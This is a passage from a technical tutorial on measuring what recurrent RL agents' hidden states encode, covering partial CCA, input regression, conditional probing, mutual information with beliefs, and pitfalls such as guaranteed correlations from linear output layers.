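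$$\rho_{hy|x} = \frac{0.60 - 0.80\times0.75}{0.60\times0.66} = 0,$$

so the input accounts for the whole correlation of 0.60. Now take a unit that correlates at 0.80 with both the target and the input, while target and input correlate at only 0.50:

$$\rho_{hy|x} = \frac{0.80 - 0.80\times0.50}{0.60\times0.87} \approx 0.77.$$

This unit depends on the input as heavily as the other one, yet most of its correlation with the target survives.

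### Partial and part CCA

Rao (1969), in *Partial canonical correlations*, extended the idea from single variables to sets of variables. As *Partial Wavelet Canonical Coherence for Nonstationary Signals with High Dimensional Confounders* (2026) summarises it, partial CCA removes the linear influence of a third set from both of the others and then runs ordinary CCA on the residuals. For an agent, the third set is the input matrix $X$, with a column of ones added. The matrix

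$$R_X = I - XX^{+},$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$, turns any column into its residual after regression on the input. Partial CCA is CCA between $R_XH$ and $R_XY$.

The same calculation can start from covariances, as in *Robust Non-linear Wiener-Granger Causality For Large High-dimensional Data* (2015). Each covariance matrix loses the part that runs through the input,

$$C_{HY|X} = C_{HY} - C_{HX}C_{XX}^{-1}C_{XY},$$

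and likewise for $C_{HH|X}$ and $C_{YY|X}$. The partial canonical correlations are then the singular values of

$$M_{\text{partial}} = C_{HH|X}^{-1/2}\; C_{HY|X}\; C_{YY|X}^{-1/2}.$$

Subtracting the input from one side only is called part CCA in Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*. It has a close algebraic relation to partial CCA. The matrix $R_X$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so

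$$(R_XH)^\top Y = (R_XH)^\top (R_XY).$$

The covariance between the two sets is the same in both methods, and only the whitening differs. If we subtract the input from the hidden activity alone, the last factor in $M_{\text{partial}}$ becomes $C_{YY}^{-1/2}$. If we subtract it from the task variables alone, the first factor becomes $C_{HH}^{-1/2}$. For the two single-unit examples, the four correlations are:

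| Input subtracted from | Unit with $r_{xy}=0.75$ | Unit with $r_{xy}=0.50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0 | 0.77 |
| Hidden activity only | 0 | 0.67 |
| Target only | 0 | 0.46 |

For a single target, the squared correlation in the "hidden activity only" row (the part correlation) is the share of the target's total variance that the hidden state explains beyond what the input already explains. In the last column, this is 44%. The squared partial correlation, 59%, is the share of only the variance that the input left unexplained. The two can differ greatly, so a partial correlation reported alone can make a small contribution look large. For example, if the input explains 99% of a target's variance and the hidden state contains exactly the missing 1%, the partial correlation is 1.0 and the part correlation is 0.1.

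Subtracting what the input explains from the target, but not from the hidden state, shows how well the unaltered hidden state predicts the rest of the target. This is of some practical interest because the output layers receive $h_t$ with its copy of the input included. The figure of 0.46 is low because the copied input acts as noise in a single unit. With many units, CCA can cancel that noise if another unit carries only the input.

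The regression on the input is part of the fit, so its coefficients should come from the fitting episodes and be applied unchanged to the held-out ones. Regressing out the input also makes chance correlations larger, because it leaves fewer dimensions. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 independent samples and 256 units, the expected $R^2$ for a pure-noise target was 0.26. Regressing out 500 input columns reduces the dimensions from 999 to 499 and raises the expected $R^2$ to $256/499$, or 0.51.

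The usual permutation test, which shuffles the rows of one data set, does not correct for this. Winkler and colleagues show that shuffling residuals produces too many false positives. Residuals from $N$ rows and $R$ input columns occupy only $N-R$ dimensions, but shuffled residuals can spread over up to $N$. Chance correlations are larger in the smaller space, so the real correlations exceed the shuffled ones too often. Winkler and colleagues instead find a matrix $Q$ with $N-R$ perpendicular columns such that $QQ^\top = R_X$, and shuffle the rows of $Q^\top H$ or $Q^\top Y$. Multiplying the data by $Q^\top$ does not change the canonical correlations between the residuals.

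Even then, the test assumes that the original rows were independent, but the steps of an episode aren't. For grouped data, Winkler and colleagues describe a variant that drops some rows and keeps each remaining row matched to its original row, so that the shuffling can respect the groups, which in a rollout would be episodes.

### Perpendicular directions in activity space

Neuroscientists often use "orthogonalising" in a geometrical sense. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to watch coloured moving dots and report either their main direction or their main colour, depending on a cue. They recorded 1,402 single neurons and small groups of neurons, most of which responded to several task variables at once. To separate these variables, they used a method now known as targeted dimensionality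 reduction.

The method begins with a regression for each neuron $i$ and time $t$ across trials $k$:

$$r_{i,t}(k) = \beta^{\text{choice}}_{i,t}\,\text{choice}(k) + \beta^{\text{motion}}_{i,t}\,\text{motion}(k) + \beta^{\text{colour}}_{i,t}\,\text{colour}(k) + \beta^{\text{context}}_{i,t}\,\text{context}(k) + \beta^{0}_{i,t}.$$

The choice coefficients of all neurons form a vector in activity space that describes how the population's activity changes with choice when the other three variables stay fixed. Each of the other variables has a vector formed the same way. Mante and colleagues reduced noise by projecting these vectors onto the first 12 principal components of the activity, then made the four vectors perpendicular to each other.

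*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes the last steps of a similar analysis. For each variable, it keeps the vector from the time when that vector is longest. It places these vectors side by side in a matrix $B$ and factors it as $B = QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R$ is a triangular matrix unrelated to $R_X$. The first column of $Q$ points the same way as the first column of $B$, and each later column points along what remains of the matching column of $B$ after its overlap with the earlier columns is removed. A choice axis is therefore sure to be free of the input directions only if the input vectors come before the choice vector in $B$.

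The same regression works on artificial networks. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* applied it to a recurrent network and included the network's two inputs among the regressors. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* applied it to both recorded neurons and trained recurrent networks.

Signals that lie along perpendicular axes can still be correlated. Suppose unit 1 carries the input $x$, unit 2 carries the target $y$, and the two correlate at 0.75 over the rollout. Their axes are perpendicular, but regressing out the input would remove 56% of the variance along the $y$ axis. Now suppose a single unit carries $x + m$, where $m$ is a memory unrelated to the current input. Both signals lie along the same axis, so removing the input's axis removes the memory too. Regressing out $x$ leaves the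 memory intact, so the partial correlation between the unit and $m$, controlling for $x$, is 1.

Mante and colleagues found a milder form of this overlap in one of their monkeys. The coefficients for colour and choice correlated strongly across neurons, and the orthogonalised colour axis accounted for only a small share of the variance. The researchers concluded that this monkey's brain processed colour differently from the other's. The small share alone would be weak evidence for that, because orthogonalising the two vectors in the reverse order would presumably have reduced the choice axis's share instead.

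Geometry helps an analyst judge whether a later layer could read one variable without interference from another. The analyst needs the regression to find out whether the hidden state contains information beyond the current input.

### Which columns count as input

Everything that enters the recurrent layer at step $t$ belongs in $X$. For the dot-motion agent, this includes the previous action and the previous reward. If $X$ holds only the visual features, a copy of the previous action remains after the subtraction and may be mistaken for memory, or even for a plan if the agent tends to repeat its actions.

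The result also depends on where in the network we measure the input. The 64 numbers that the dot-motion agent's LSTM receives from its convolutional network may already encode the direction of motion. If they do, regressing them out removes direction, while regressing out the pixels mostly leaves it, because direction is not a weighted sum of brightness values. The 64 numbers are the better choice for studying what the LSTM adds, and the pixels are better for studying the whole agent.

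Linear regression removes only the input's linear effects. If a unit responds to the square of an input that is symmetric around zero, the regression detects no relation and leaves the unit unchanged. LSTMs do respond nonlinearly. Morcos and colleagues ran LSTM language models for 20 steps and used CCA to compare their hidden states at different steps. CCA similarity was low until late in the sequence when each step had a new word, but high even early on when they repeated one input.

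Bakker's T-maze does not have this problem, because any function of its four observations (011, 110, 101 and 010) is a weighted sum of the three bits plus a constant. In other small environments, giving $X$ one column per distinct observation has the same effect. In larger ones, the analyst can reset the LSTM's memory to zero (which can't be done with a brain), feed it the current input for a single step, and add the resulting 128 activities to $X$. The regression then also removes whatever the trained gates would compute from the input without any memory.

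Subtraction can also remove variables that the agent uses. At the junction of the T-maze, the agent observes 010, which means it has to turn. The variable "at the junction" is a function of the current observation, so its residual is zero on every row and its partial correlation is undefined, even though the agent's choice depends on it. Input-orthogonalised results are about memory, so a variable's absence from them does not show whether it guides behaviour.

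Removing what the input explains can also create a correlation between a variable and the hidden state. Let $p$ be a prediction and let the observation be $x = p + e$, where the surprise $e$ is independent of $p$ and has the same variance. A hidden unit that holds only the surprise, $h = x - p$, has zero correlation with $p$. After we remove what $x$ linearly explains from both $h$ and $p$, their correlation is −1, because $p = x - h$. An output layer that receives only this unit could not recover $p$, which is a good reason to report the plain correlation next to the partial one.

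### How much memory the regression removes

When inputs change slowly, the current input resembles earlier ones, and the regression assigns to it some of what is really memory. Consider a unit that keeps 90% of its previous value and adds the new input:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

The current input accounts for 19% of the unit's variance if successive inputs are independent. That share rises to 55%, with no change in how the unit works, if the input drifts with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps that decays geometrically over longer gaps.

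One might regress out earlier inputs as well, to be thorough. The hidden state, however, is a deterministic function of its starting value and the inputs received since:

$$h_t = F(h_0, x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t).$$

Everything the agent remembers came from its inputs, so a long enough input history explains all of it. For the unit above with independent inputs, regressing out the last $k$ inputs leaves $0.81^k$ of its variance, or 81% after one input, 12% after ten and 1.5% after twenty. In the T-maze, a window of 51 observations extends from the junction back to the cue, so regressing it out removes the memory that the task requires.

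The length of the window therefore determines how old the information in the residual must be. If $X$ contains only the current input, the residual contains anything carried over from the previous step or earlier, whereas with ten inputs it contains only what the agent has held for at least ten steps. The dot-motion agent's current input is already a short history because it consists of four stacked frames.

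### Conditional probing

Language researchers faced the same problem with word identity. A model's internal representation of a word predicts whether the word is a noun or a verb, but so does the word itself. The common solution, called baselined probing, is to train one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and subtract the baseline probe's score from the first probe's. The study of Sokoban agents used this method with the observation as the baseline.

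Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this difference can be misleading when the representation and the baseline know different things. A representation that contained only what the word itself leaves ambiguous would score below the baseline, because most words are unambiguous. They therefore give the probe the baseline $B$ and the representation $\phi$ together, and measure

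$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0]),$$

where the zeros stand in for the missing representation. The representation then loses nothing by lacking what the baseline already provides.

With linear regression and explained variance as the score, this difference equals the squared part correlation from the table. For the unit whose target correlates with the input at 0.50, the input alone explains 25% of the target and both together explain 69%, so the conditional score is 0.44. Baselined probing gives $0.64 - 0.25 = 0.39$. For the other unit, the conditional score is 0, while baselined probing gives −0.20, which could wrongly suggest that the hidden state makes predictions worse.

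Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers. For coarse part-of-speech tags, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits of usable information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop between layers came from the second layer losing information about the word itself, which the baseline already supplied. For grammatical relations between words, the correction was proportionally smaller. Baselined probing gave 0.99 and 0.81 bits, and conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87.

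For an agent, $B$ would be the input $x_t$. Conditional probing suits categorical targets such as actions, and it can use nonlinear probes, which handle nonlinear traces better than subtraction does. However, it scores only one target at a time and gives no canonical directions. It also scores the surprise unit as if it fully encoded $p$, for the same reason that partial correlation does.

### Demixed PCA and an agent modelled on the hippocampus

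Demixed principal component analysis separates task variables by averaging. It first averages the activity over all trials that share the same labels, separately for each time point. It then splits these averages $\bar H$ into a part that depends only on time, a part for each label, and parts for their interactions. For each part $H_\phi$ it looks for a few directions from which a linear map can rebuild that part out of the full activity, by minimising

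$$\lVert H_\phi - \bar H D_\phi F_\phi \rVert^2.$$

The columns of $D_\phi$ read out the components, and $F_\phi$ maps them back to the units. This is a reduced-rank regression whose targets are averages of the activity itself.

*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta et al., 2025) used it to compare artificial agents with rats. Both had to find a reward in a T-maze under two rules, one that kept the reward in the same place in the room and one that always rewarded the same turn. The recurrent agent had a first layer of 50 GRU units and a second, non-recurrent layer, from which a readout estimated the value of each action. A comparison agent had no recurrent units. The analysis covered the second layer of each agent and 612 neurons from the rats' hippocampus, with time, rule, and correct or incorrect outcome as the variables.

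The rule accounted for 27% of the variance in the recurrent agent and 37% in the rats. Interactions between variables accounted for 13% in the recurrent agent and 17% in the rats, compared with 37% in the agent without recurrence, which never learned the room-based rule. The two rules were linearly separable along the recurrent agent's rule components but not along those of the agent without recurrence.

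The comparison agent also shows why the analysis should account for the current input. This agent had no memory, yet its activity contained a time component that decayed much like the recurrent agent's, and Pedamonti and colleagues found no difference in how well the two agents' outcome components matched those of the rats. An agent's view changes as it walks through a maze, so activity that only follows the view also varies with time. Demixed PCA could not remove this effect because the observation was not among the labels. The study's evidence for memory is therefore stronger for the rule than for time or outcome.

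Demixed PCA also needs trials for every combination of labels. The agents learned the turn-based rule perfectly, so there were no incorrect trials for it, even though the team took the activity from an intermediate stage of training. A well-trained agent will leave many combinations without trials.

### Separating input from dynamics

Regression treats each row separately. Dynamical models instead describe how activity moves from one step to the next, in the simplest case as

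$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t,$$

where $A$ describes the intrinsic dynamics and $B$ the effect of the input. *BRAID*, which fits a nonlinear model of this kind to neural activity and behaviour, warns that leaving out even easily measured inputs can lead researchers to mistake input-driven changes for intrinsic ones.

*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* fits a model to recordings from frontal cortex and suggests that inputs dominate early in a decision and intrinsic dynamics later. If an agent behaves similarly, subtracting what the current input explains will remove much more from early rows than from late ones, so it makes sense to report results by time within the trial.

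*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* found that models in which context changes the inputs and models in which it changes the recurrent dynamics could both explain the prefrontal data. Fitting models may therefore not be enough to identify the mechanism, and the paper proposes perturbing the activity or the inputs to distinguish the two.

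An artificial agent's weights are available, so an analyst does not need to infer $A$ and $B$. The analyst can record the two terms of the LSTM's cell-state update separately, the carried-over $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and the newly added $i_t \odot g_t$, and run CCA on the carried-over term. The current input still affects this term through the forget gate, but only by scaling what was already there. Unlike regression, this method does not discard a memory just because it resembles the current input.

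### CCA on recurrent agents without the regression

Two studies that applied CCA to recurrent agents separated memory from input by other means. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) built this separation into the agent, which passes only selected parts of the observation to its recurrent memory and keeps a separate representation of the current observation. In the video game Breakout, the researchers ran CCA between the agent's activity and both the ball's velocity and the number of bricks destroyed. The memory activity fell into four clusters, while the first canonical variate of the current-observation representation rose with the number of missing bricks. We would expect this division if the memory handles what the current frame leaves out, because a single frame shows which bricks are missing but not how the ball is moving.

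Li and colleagues used an untrained network as a control. They replayed recorded observations to trained agents until the hidden state settled into a repeating cycle, then averaged it over each cycle. They represented the agent's path through the maze or game level as a map whose values fade with distance from the path. CCA between the averages and the maps gave correlations above 0.7 for each of the first ten pairs, both in GRU agents and in agents built on Mamba, a newer type of recurrent layer. In a random network constrained to output the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the first three pairs.

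The control shows that most of the alignment depends on training, but not that it depends on memory. A trained network without memory would also respond differently to the views along different paths, and averaging its responses over a cycle would preserve some of that difference. Averaging the inputs over each cycle and regressing them out of both sets would directly test whether the alignment depends on memory.

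## Finding state in the hidden units

A hidden state can contain information about the past without representing the state of the environment. An agent that stored a list of its last hundred observations would pass the regression test for memory, since the list predicts things that the current input does not. A representation of state should also discard details of the history that don't affect what happens next. In the T-maze with random movements, the agent can reach square 20 by many routes. If it tracks the state, its hidden activity should be nearly the same after every route that leads to the same belief.

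### Why theory points to the belief

Let $\eta_t$ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done up to step $t$. The best return it can expect after taking action $a$ depends on the history only through the belief:

$$Q(\eta_t, a) = Q(B_t, a).$$

As Lambrechts and colleagues point out, a recurrent network could learn to compute the belief update itself, which would give it enough information to predict returns. But the theory shows only that the belief is sufficient, and an agent can often manage with less. In the plain 50-step T-maze, the current observation shows whether the agent is in the corridor or at the junction, so the best policy needs to remember only one bit, the goal's side. A network that predicts the return also needs the distance to the junction. The agent's square and the goal's side together distinguish 102 states, or $\log_2 102 \approx 6.7$ bits if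 the agent visits all of them equally often. We should expect a network that estimates values to hold more of the belief than one that only picks actions.

### Ball velocity and bricks in Breakout

In *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Breakout agent uses an attention mechanism to select which part of each frame its recurrent memory receives. Its policy and value estimates are linear readouts of this memory and the output of a feedforward network that processes the whole frame. The main text describes the recurrent part only as an RNN, so it may not be an LSTM.

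CCA revealed four clusters in the recurrent activity, one for each of the ball's four directions of travel. Velocity has a horizontal and a vertical component, so CCA can find at most two pairs of variates. A memory that encoded only the sign of each component would produce four clusters.

The researchers plotted the recurrent activity against velocity and the feedforward activity against the number of bricks destroyed. To confirm that the two parts separate this information, we would also need to see recurrent activity plotted against bricks and feedforward activity against velocity. The feedforward activity might well correlate with velocity, because a good player moves the paddle to where the ball is heading, so the positions of ball and paddle in a single frame partly reveal the ball's direction. The number of bricks destroyed is also ambiguous, because it only rises as the agent clears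 the screen and will correlate with anything else that changes steadily over a game. The plots therefore show that the recurrent activity contains information about direction, but they don't show how strongly, or that the feedforward activity lacks this information.

The agent's scores provide some indirect support. In a version of Breakout that blacks out each frame with probability one half, the agent scored 83 on average, compared with 21 for an LSTM agent and 27 for a feedforward agent that received the last eight frames. When the researchers replaced the attention mechanism with a fixed selection, which can't follow the ball, the score fell to 26.

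The same paper tests hidden state more directly in a traffic-light task, where the agent sees cars only near the junction and a car can take 32 steps to drive round and reappear. A decoder trained on the activity of both parts reconstructed the whole road fairly well, including the stretch out of view. The activity can't encode an unseen car's position by copying the current observation, though a decoder can also fill in some of the road from typical traffic patterns.

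Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, studied agents with a further division. They trained several architectures on a naturalistic navigation task, and an agent with specialised modules for state representation, value and action learned and generalised better than agents with less specialised ones. Its state representation was a weighted combination of prediction and observation. A belief update has this form as well. For a position with Gaussian uncertainty, the updated estimate is

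$$\text{prediction} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(\text{observation} - \text{prediction}),$$

where $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error and $R$ that of the observation's. A copy of the observation would put all the weight on the second term. This suggests an experiment for any agent in a simulator: make the observations noisier and check whether the hidden state's estimate moves towards the prediction.

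An analyst can use a modular design to decide where to look for state, but a module's label is not evidence of what the module contains. Garcin and colleagues, for example, found that the actor still contained information about returns when it was separated from the critic.

### Bits of belief in a hidden state

For small environments with known rules, an analyst can compute the belief and compare it with the hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues did this during training for agents that learn action values. They tested five types of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, a simplified GRU called the minimal gated unit (MGU), and two bistable cells (BRC and nBRC) designed for long memories. Each network had two recurrent layers with a hidden size of 32.

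Their measure was mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another:

$$I(h;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,B)}{p(h)\,p(B)}\right].$$

It is zero only if the two are independent. Nobody knows these probabilities for a trained network, so they estimated a lower bound with a second neural network, $T$. This network receives pairs of a hidden state and a belief, some from the same step and some shuffled, and training maximises

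$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\,[T(h,B)] \;-\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\,[e^{T(h,B)}].$$

The expression never exceeds the true mutual information (in units of 1.44 bits, because of the natural logarithm). A better $T$ brings it closer.

Besides the T-mazes, the researchers used Mountain Hike, a task in which an agent walks towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder version, the agent isn't given the direction it is facing at the start. Positions in this task are continuous, so they approximated the belief with a set of simulated positions that they updated after every action and observation.

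Information about the belief rose during training along with the return. In the 50-step T-maze, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.7, and no agent with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return. One bit is enough for the best policy, so these networks held far more than their behaviour required, as we would expect from networks that have to predict values. In a 100-step maze the best agents reached about 7.0 of 7.7 bits. The correlations between information and return were:

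| Task | All five cells | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The LSTM struggled to reach a high return in the T-mazes, and it also held less information about the belief there.

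These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they pool measurements from different points in training, and anything that improves with training will correlate with the return. The agent's own behaviour also affects the measure. An agent that keeps bumping into the wall near the start visits few squares, so there is less to know about where it is, and its mutual information is low however good its memory. Lambrechts and colleagues addressed this second problem by repeating the GRU measurement on histories from increasingly random policies, up to a fully random one. The information still rose during training. A fully random policy does not change as the network learns, so the rise must come from the network.

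They also tested whether agents keep only the useful part of the belief. They added one or four randomly drifting variables that have no effect on reward, along with noisy observations of them. In the GRU, information about the relevant variables increased during training and information about the irrelevant ones decreased, and both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. Other cells mostly behaved the same way, although the BRC showed no decrease in the T-maze. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the GRU still held more information about them than about the maze, because there is more to know about four drifting numbers than about 102 states. The trend during training is therefore a better guide to relevance than the amount of information.

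### What mutual information detects that CCA misses

Linear CCA can miss a dependence completely. Suppose the goal's side is +1 or −1 with equal probability, unit 1 is +1 or −1 at random, and unit 2 equals unit 1 multiplied by the side. No weighted sum of the two units correlates with the side, so the canonical correlation is 0. But the product of the units equals the side, so the mutual information between the units and the side is one bit.

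Another example distinguishes three measures that all seem to test whether the hidden state contains the agent's position. A single noiseless unit counts the 51 squares of the T-maze, the agent visits each square equally often, and the targets are 51 columns of zeros and ones, with one column per square.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 5.7 bits, the maximum |
| First canonical correlation | 1.0, with no further pairs |
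| Variance in the 51 columns that a linear regression explains | 2% |

All three results are correct, but they describe different things. Mutual information is at its maximum because the count identifies the square. CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns, the square number, that matches the unit perfectly. The regression explains almost nothing because no multiple of a count is high on square 20 and low on squares 19 and 21.

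Which measure matters depends on what comes after the hidden state. A linear output layer can't recover the side from the two-unit code, so mutual information would overstate what that layer can use. A head with nonlinear layers could recover it by computing the product. Mutual information is also unchanged by any invertible transformation, even one that makes the code unusable in practice, and it doesn't provide a direction in activity space that an experimenter could change. It is reasonable to run CCA first, then estimate mutual information where the correlations are low to find out whether the variable is absent or only encoded nonlinearly.

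### Networks trained only to estimate value

An agent that learns to act influences which states it visits, and this complicates the comparison with beliefs. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training GRU networks to predict reward without taking actions. The networks were trained on a simulation of an experiment on mice, in which a reward follows an odour after 6 to 14 steps of 200 milliseconds each. In the harder of two versions, no reward arrives on 10% of trials.

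In that version, the belief changes even when nothing happens. Just after the odour, the probability that no reward will come is 0.10. If half of the possible rewards would have arrived by now and none has, it is $0.10/(0.10+0.45) = 0.18$, and at nine-tenths it is 0.53. Hennig and colleagues modelled the task with 25 states, which count the steps since the odour or since the last trial. The value is then a weighted sum of the belief,

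$$V_t = \sum_{k=1}^{25} V(k)\,B_t(k),$$

so the network has to output just one number, while the belief has 25 entries.

A linear regression predicted the whole belief from the hidden state on held-out trials. For networks with 50 units, it explained 67% of the belief's variance in the version of the task with missing rewards and 61% in the version without. Before training, with random weights, the same networks already scored 41% and 38%, more than half of their final scores. Random recurrent networks respond to each odour and reward with activity that changes over the following steps, and a regression can combine these responses to estimate how much time has passed.

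Before fitting, they also added noise to every unit, with a standard deviation 5% of the unit's own. Without this noise, the regression could have relied on tiny differences in activity. CCA has the same weakness, since it can find a variable in a direction with almost no variance.

Network size mattered more for the belief than for the value. Networks with only 2 units estimated value accurately, but the regression recovered much less of the belief from them. An accurate value estimate therefore does not show that a network holds the full belief. The untrained networks' scores also rose with the number of units, so an untrained comparison network should have as many units as the trained one.

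A network with carefully scaled random recurrent weights, in which only a linear readout was trained, could estimate value nearly as well as the fully trained networks, and the belief could also be linearly decoded from its activity. The random and trained networks differed in how long their activity took to settle when no further input came. In the version of the task with missing rewards, the belief returns to "waiting for the next odour" about 15 steps after an odour, since no reward can come later than step 14. After a reward it returns sooner, just after the shortest possible pause of 10 steps. Every trained network likewise took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, while the best of the random networks took around 200 steps in both cases.

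A random network thus keeps a trace of an old odour long after it has stopped mattering. Its hidden state differs between histories that lead to the same belief, as does a raw list of past observations. A decoder or CCA does not detect this failure, because it finds only the directions in the activity that match the belief. One remedy is to also predict the hidden state from the belief and measure how much of the hidden state's variance the belief explains. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mikulik and colleagues that compared recurrent agents with optimal ones in both directions and found that each could be converted into the other with little error.

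A second task shows that trained networks keep a state for about as long as the task requires. The reward was small or large in blocks of five trials, and only the reward itself indicated the type of block. Between trials, the example network that Hennig and colleagues examined settled into a different activity pattern in each type of block, as the belief does. When they gave the network no input for much longer than any pause in training, the two patterns merged into one.

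### When reward and state come apart

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether agents that earn reward also learn the environment's hidden state. The environments are finite automata, machines with a few states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In parity, the simplest example, the state is "even" or "odd", a 1 flips it, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The agent chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the rest. The agent receives a reward only at the end, if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Because the agent sees every symbol and the history determines the state exactly, the task requires computation and memory but not reasoning under uncertainty.

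Because the rules are known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate and express each agent's reward as a fraction of it. A linear probe on a GRU agent of 128 units measured how much of the state the agent had learned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m},$$

where $m$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. GRUs trained directly to predict the state did so almost perfectly, so a low recovery in an agent was a failure of learning and not of capacity.

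Allchin distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but the probe recovers little of it from the trained agent. This happened with an automaton that checks the final digit of product barcodes, where the probe scored only 3 percentage points above the baseline. In a planning gap, the probe recovers the state, but the agent still controls the machine badly. On a task that rewards sequences ending in 1000, the probe scored 62 points above the baseline, while the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. Across nine tasks where the agents fell clearly short of the optimum, the probe's margin ranged from 3 to 65 points, so the kind of failure could not be identified from low reward alone.

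Of 153 randomly generated automata, 106 produced perception gaps. The gaps were most common in automata like parity, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same successor, so the agent has to keep track of the state from the first symbol to the last. Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of these 103 automata and in 20 of the 50 others. When LSTM agents were trained on 33 of the automata, they showed 22 of the 24 gaps that the GRU agents had shown.

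This is probably because reward provides little information about early actions. In parity, a single later random symbol makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If half of the later steps are random, the chance that an action ten steps before the end still affects the outcome is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't yet react to later symbols, and Allchin presents it only as a possible explanation.

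Agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only 2 of the 106 perception gaps. Near-optimal reward was therefore a fairly good sign, though not a guarantee, that the state was decodable in these tasks.

### Choosing which rollouts to analyse

The results above come from the agents' own rollouts. Allchin also kept the trained networks fixed, fed them random symbol sequences, and refitted the probes. Ten more automata fell below the threshold and four rose above it, raising the number of perception gaps from 106 to 112. In a five-state counter, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the difference came mainly from how often they visited each state, not from missed states. Dividing by the headroom above the most frequent state had not removed this effect. A nonlinear probe changed the classification much less, leaving 103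 of the original 106 gaps.

In the T-maze, an agent's own behaviour can make a probe or CCA look better than it should. In successful episodes, a unit that only counts steps has a correlation of 1.0 with position. Random play only weakens this correlation. Lambrechts and colleagues used an exploration policy that goes east with probability 1/2 and in each other direction with probability 1/6. Because the agent drifts east, step count and position still correlate at about 0.91 over 150 steps, ignoring the ends of the corridor. Comparing only rows with the same step count removes the correlation. Adding one column per step count to $X$ and regressing these columns out has the same effect.

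Random play produces histories that the agent may never have seen in training, so a low score on them can mean either that the network never tracked the state or that it does so only in familiar situations. Lambrechts and colleagues found that the GRU held less information about the belief when the policy was more random. A more random policy also changes the mix of visited states, so it helps to divide the mutual information by the entropy of the belief on the same rollouts, which is the highest value the mutual information can take when the states are discrete.

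It is therefore best to analyse both the agent's own rollouts and random ones, ideally with some in between, where the agent takes a random action on about a fifth of the steps. The agent's own rollouts show what its hidden state contains in the situations it normally encounters. To test whether the same encoding holds elsewhere, we can fit the canonical directions on these rollouts and apply them unchanged to the random ones. If the correlation drops sharply but a new fit on the random rollouts restores it, the hidden state still encodes the information, but along different directions. If the new fit fails too, the original correlation probably depended on the agent's usual behaviour.

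An untrained agent acting on its own will visit different states from a trained one, so any difference in their scores reflects both memory and behaviour. Replaying the same recorded inputs, including the previous actions, to both networks removes the effect of behaviour.

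## Finding action and value in the hidden units

An agent computes its action and value estimate from its hidden state, so the hidden state must contain the information behind both. It may lack information about the environment's state, which a network can fail to track. For action and value, the design of the output layer can fix the correlation before training starts, and then we can't infer anything about what the agent learned, even from a perfect score.

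### Correlations that the output layer guarantees

Suppose the critic's output layer is linear, so that the value estimate is

$$\hat V_t = v^\top h_t + b.$$

CCA searches all weighted sums of the hidden units, including the one with weights $v$ that gives the value estimate, so the canonical correlation with that estimate is exactly 1. If no unit is redundant, the canonical direction is $v$ up to scaling, which the analyst could read from the network's weights without recording any episodes.

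Most of the usual checks don't reveal this problem. The correlation stays at 1 on held-out episodes and easily passes a permutation test. It also stays at 1 after regressing out the input, because the residual of the value estimate is the same weighted sum of the residual hidden activity. Comparing against an untrained network does reveal the problem, because the correlation there is also 1.

Many actors also have a linear output layer, which passes one number per action, called a logit, to the softmax function. CCA between the hidden state and the logits again gives correlations of 1, but the correlation with the actions themselves is lower. For an agent with two actions, Gaussian hidden activity and log-odds centred on zero, a column of zeros and ones marking the more probable action has a canonical correlation of only $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, with the hidden state. A linear classifier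 could still predict that action perfectly, so scores of 1.00 for the value estimate and 0.80 for action would not mean that the agent encodes value better.

In an LSTM, the guarantee covers only the hidden state $h_t$, because the output layer doesn't receive the cell state. Other comparisons can also produce a surprise:

| Comparison | Why the result is open |
|---|---|
| Value estimate and a separate actor's hidden state | The actor never has to output a value |
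| Value estimate or logits behind nonlinear output layers | The output need not be a weighted sum of hidden units |
| Realised return | It depends on later events that the agent can't fully predict |
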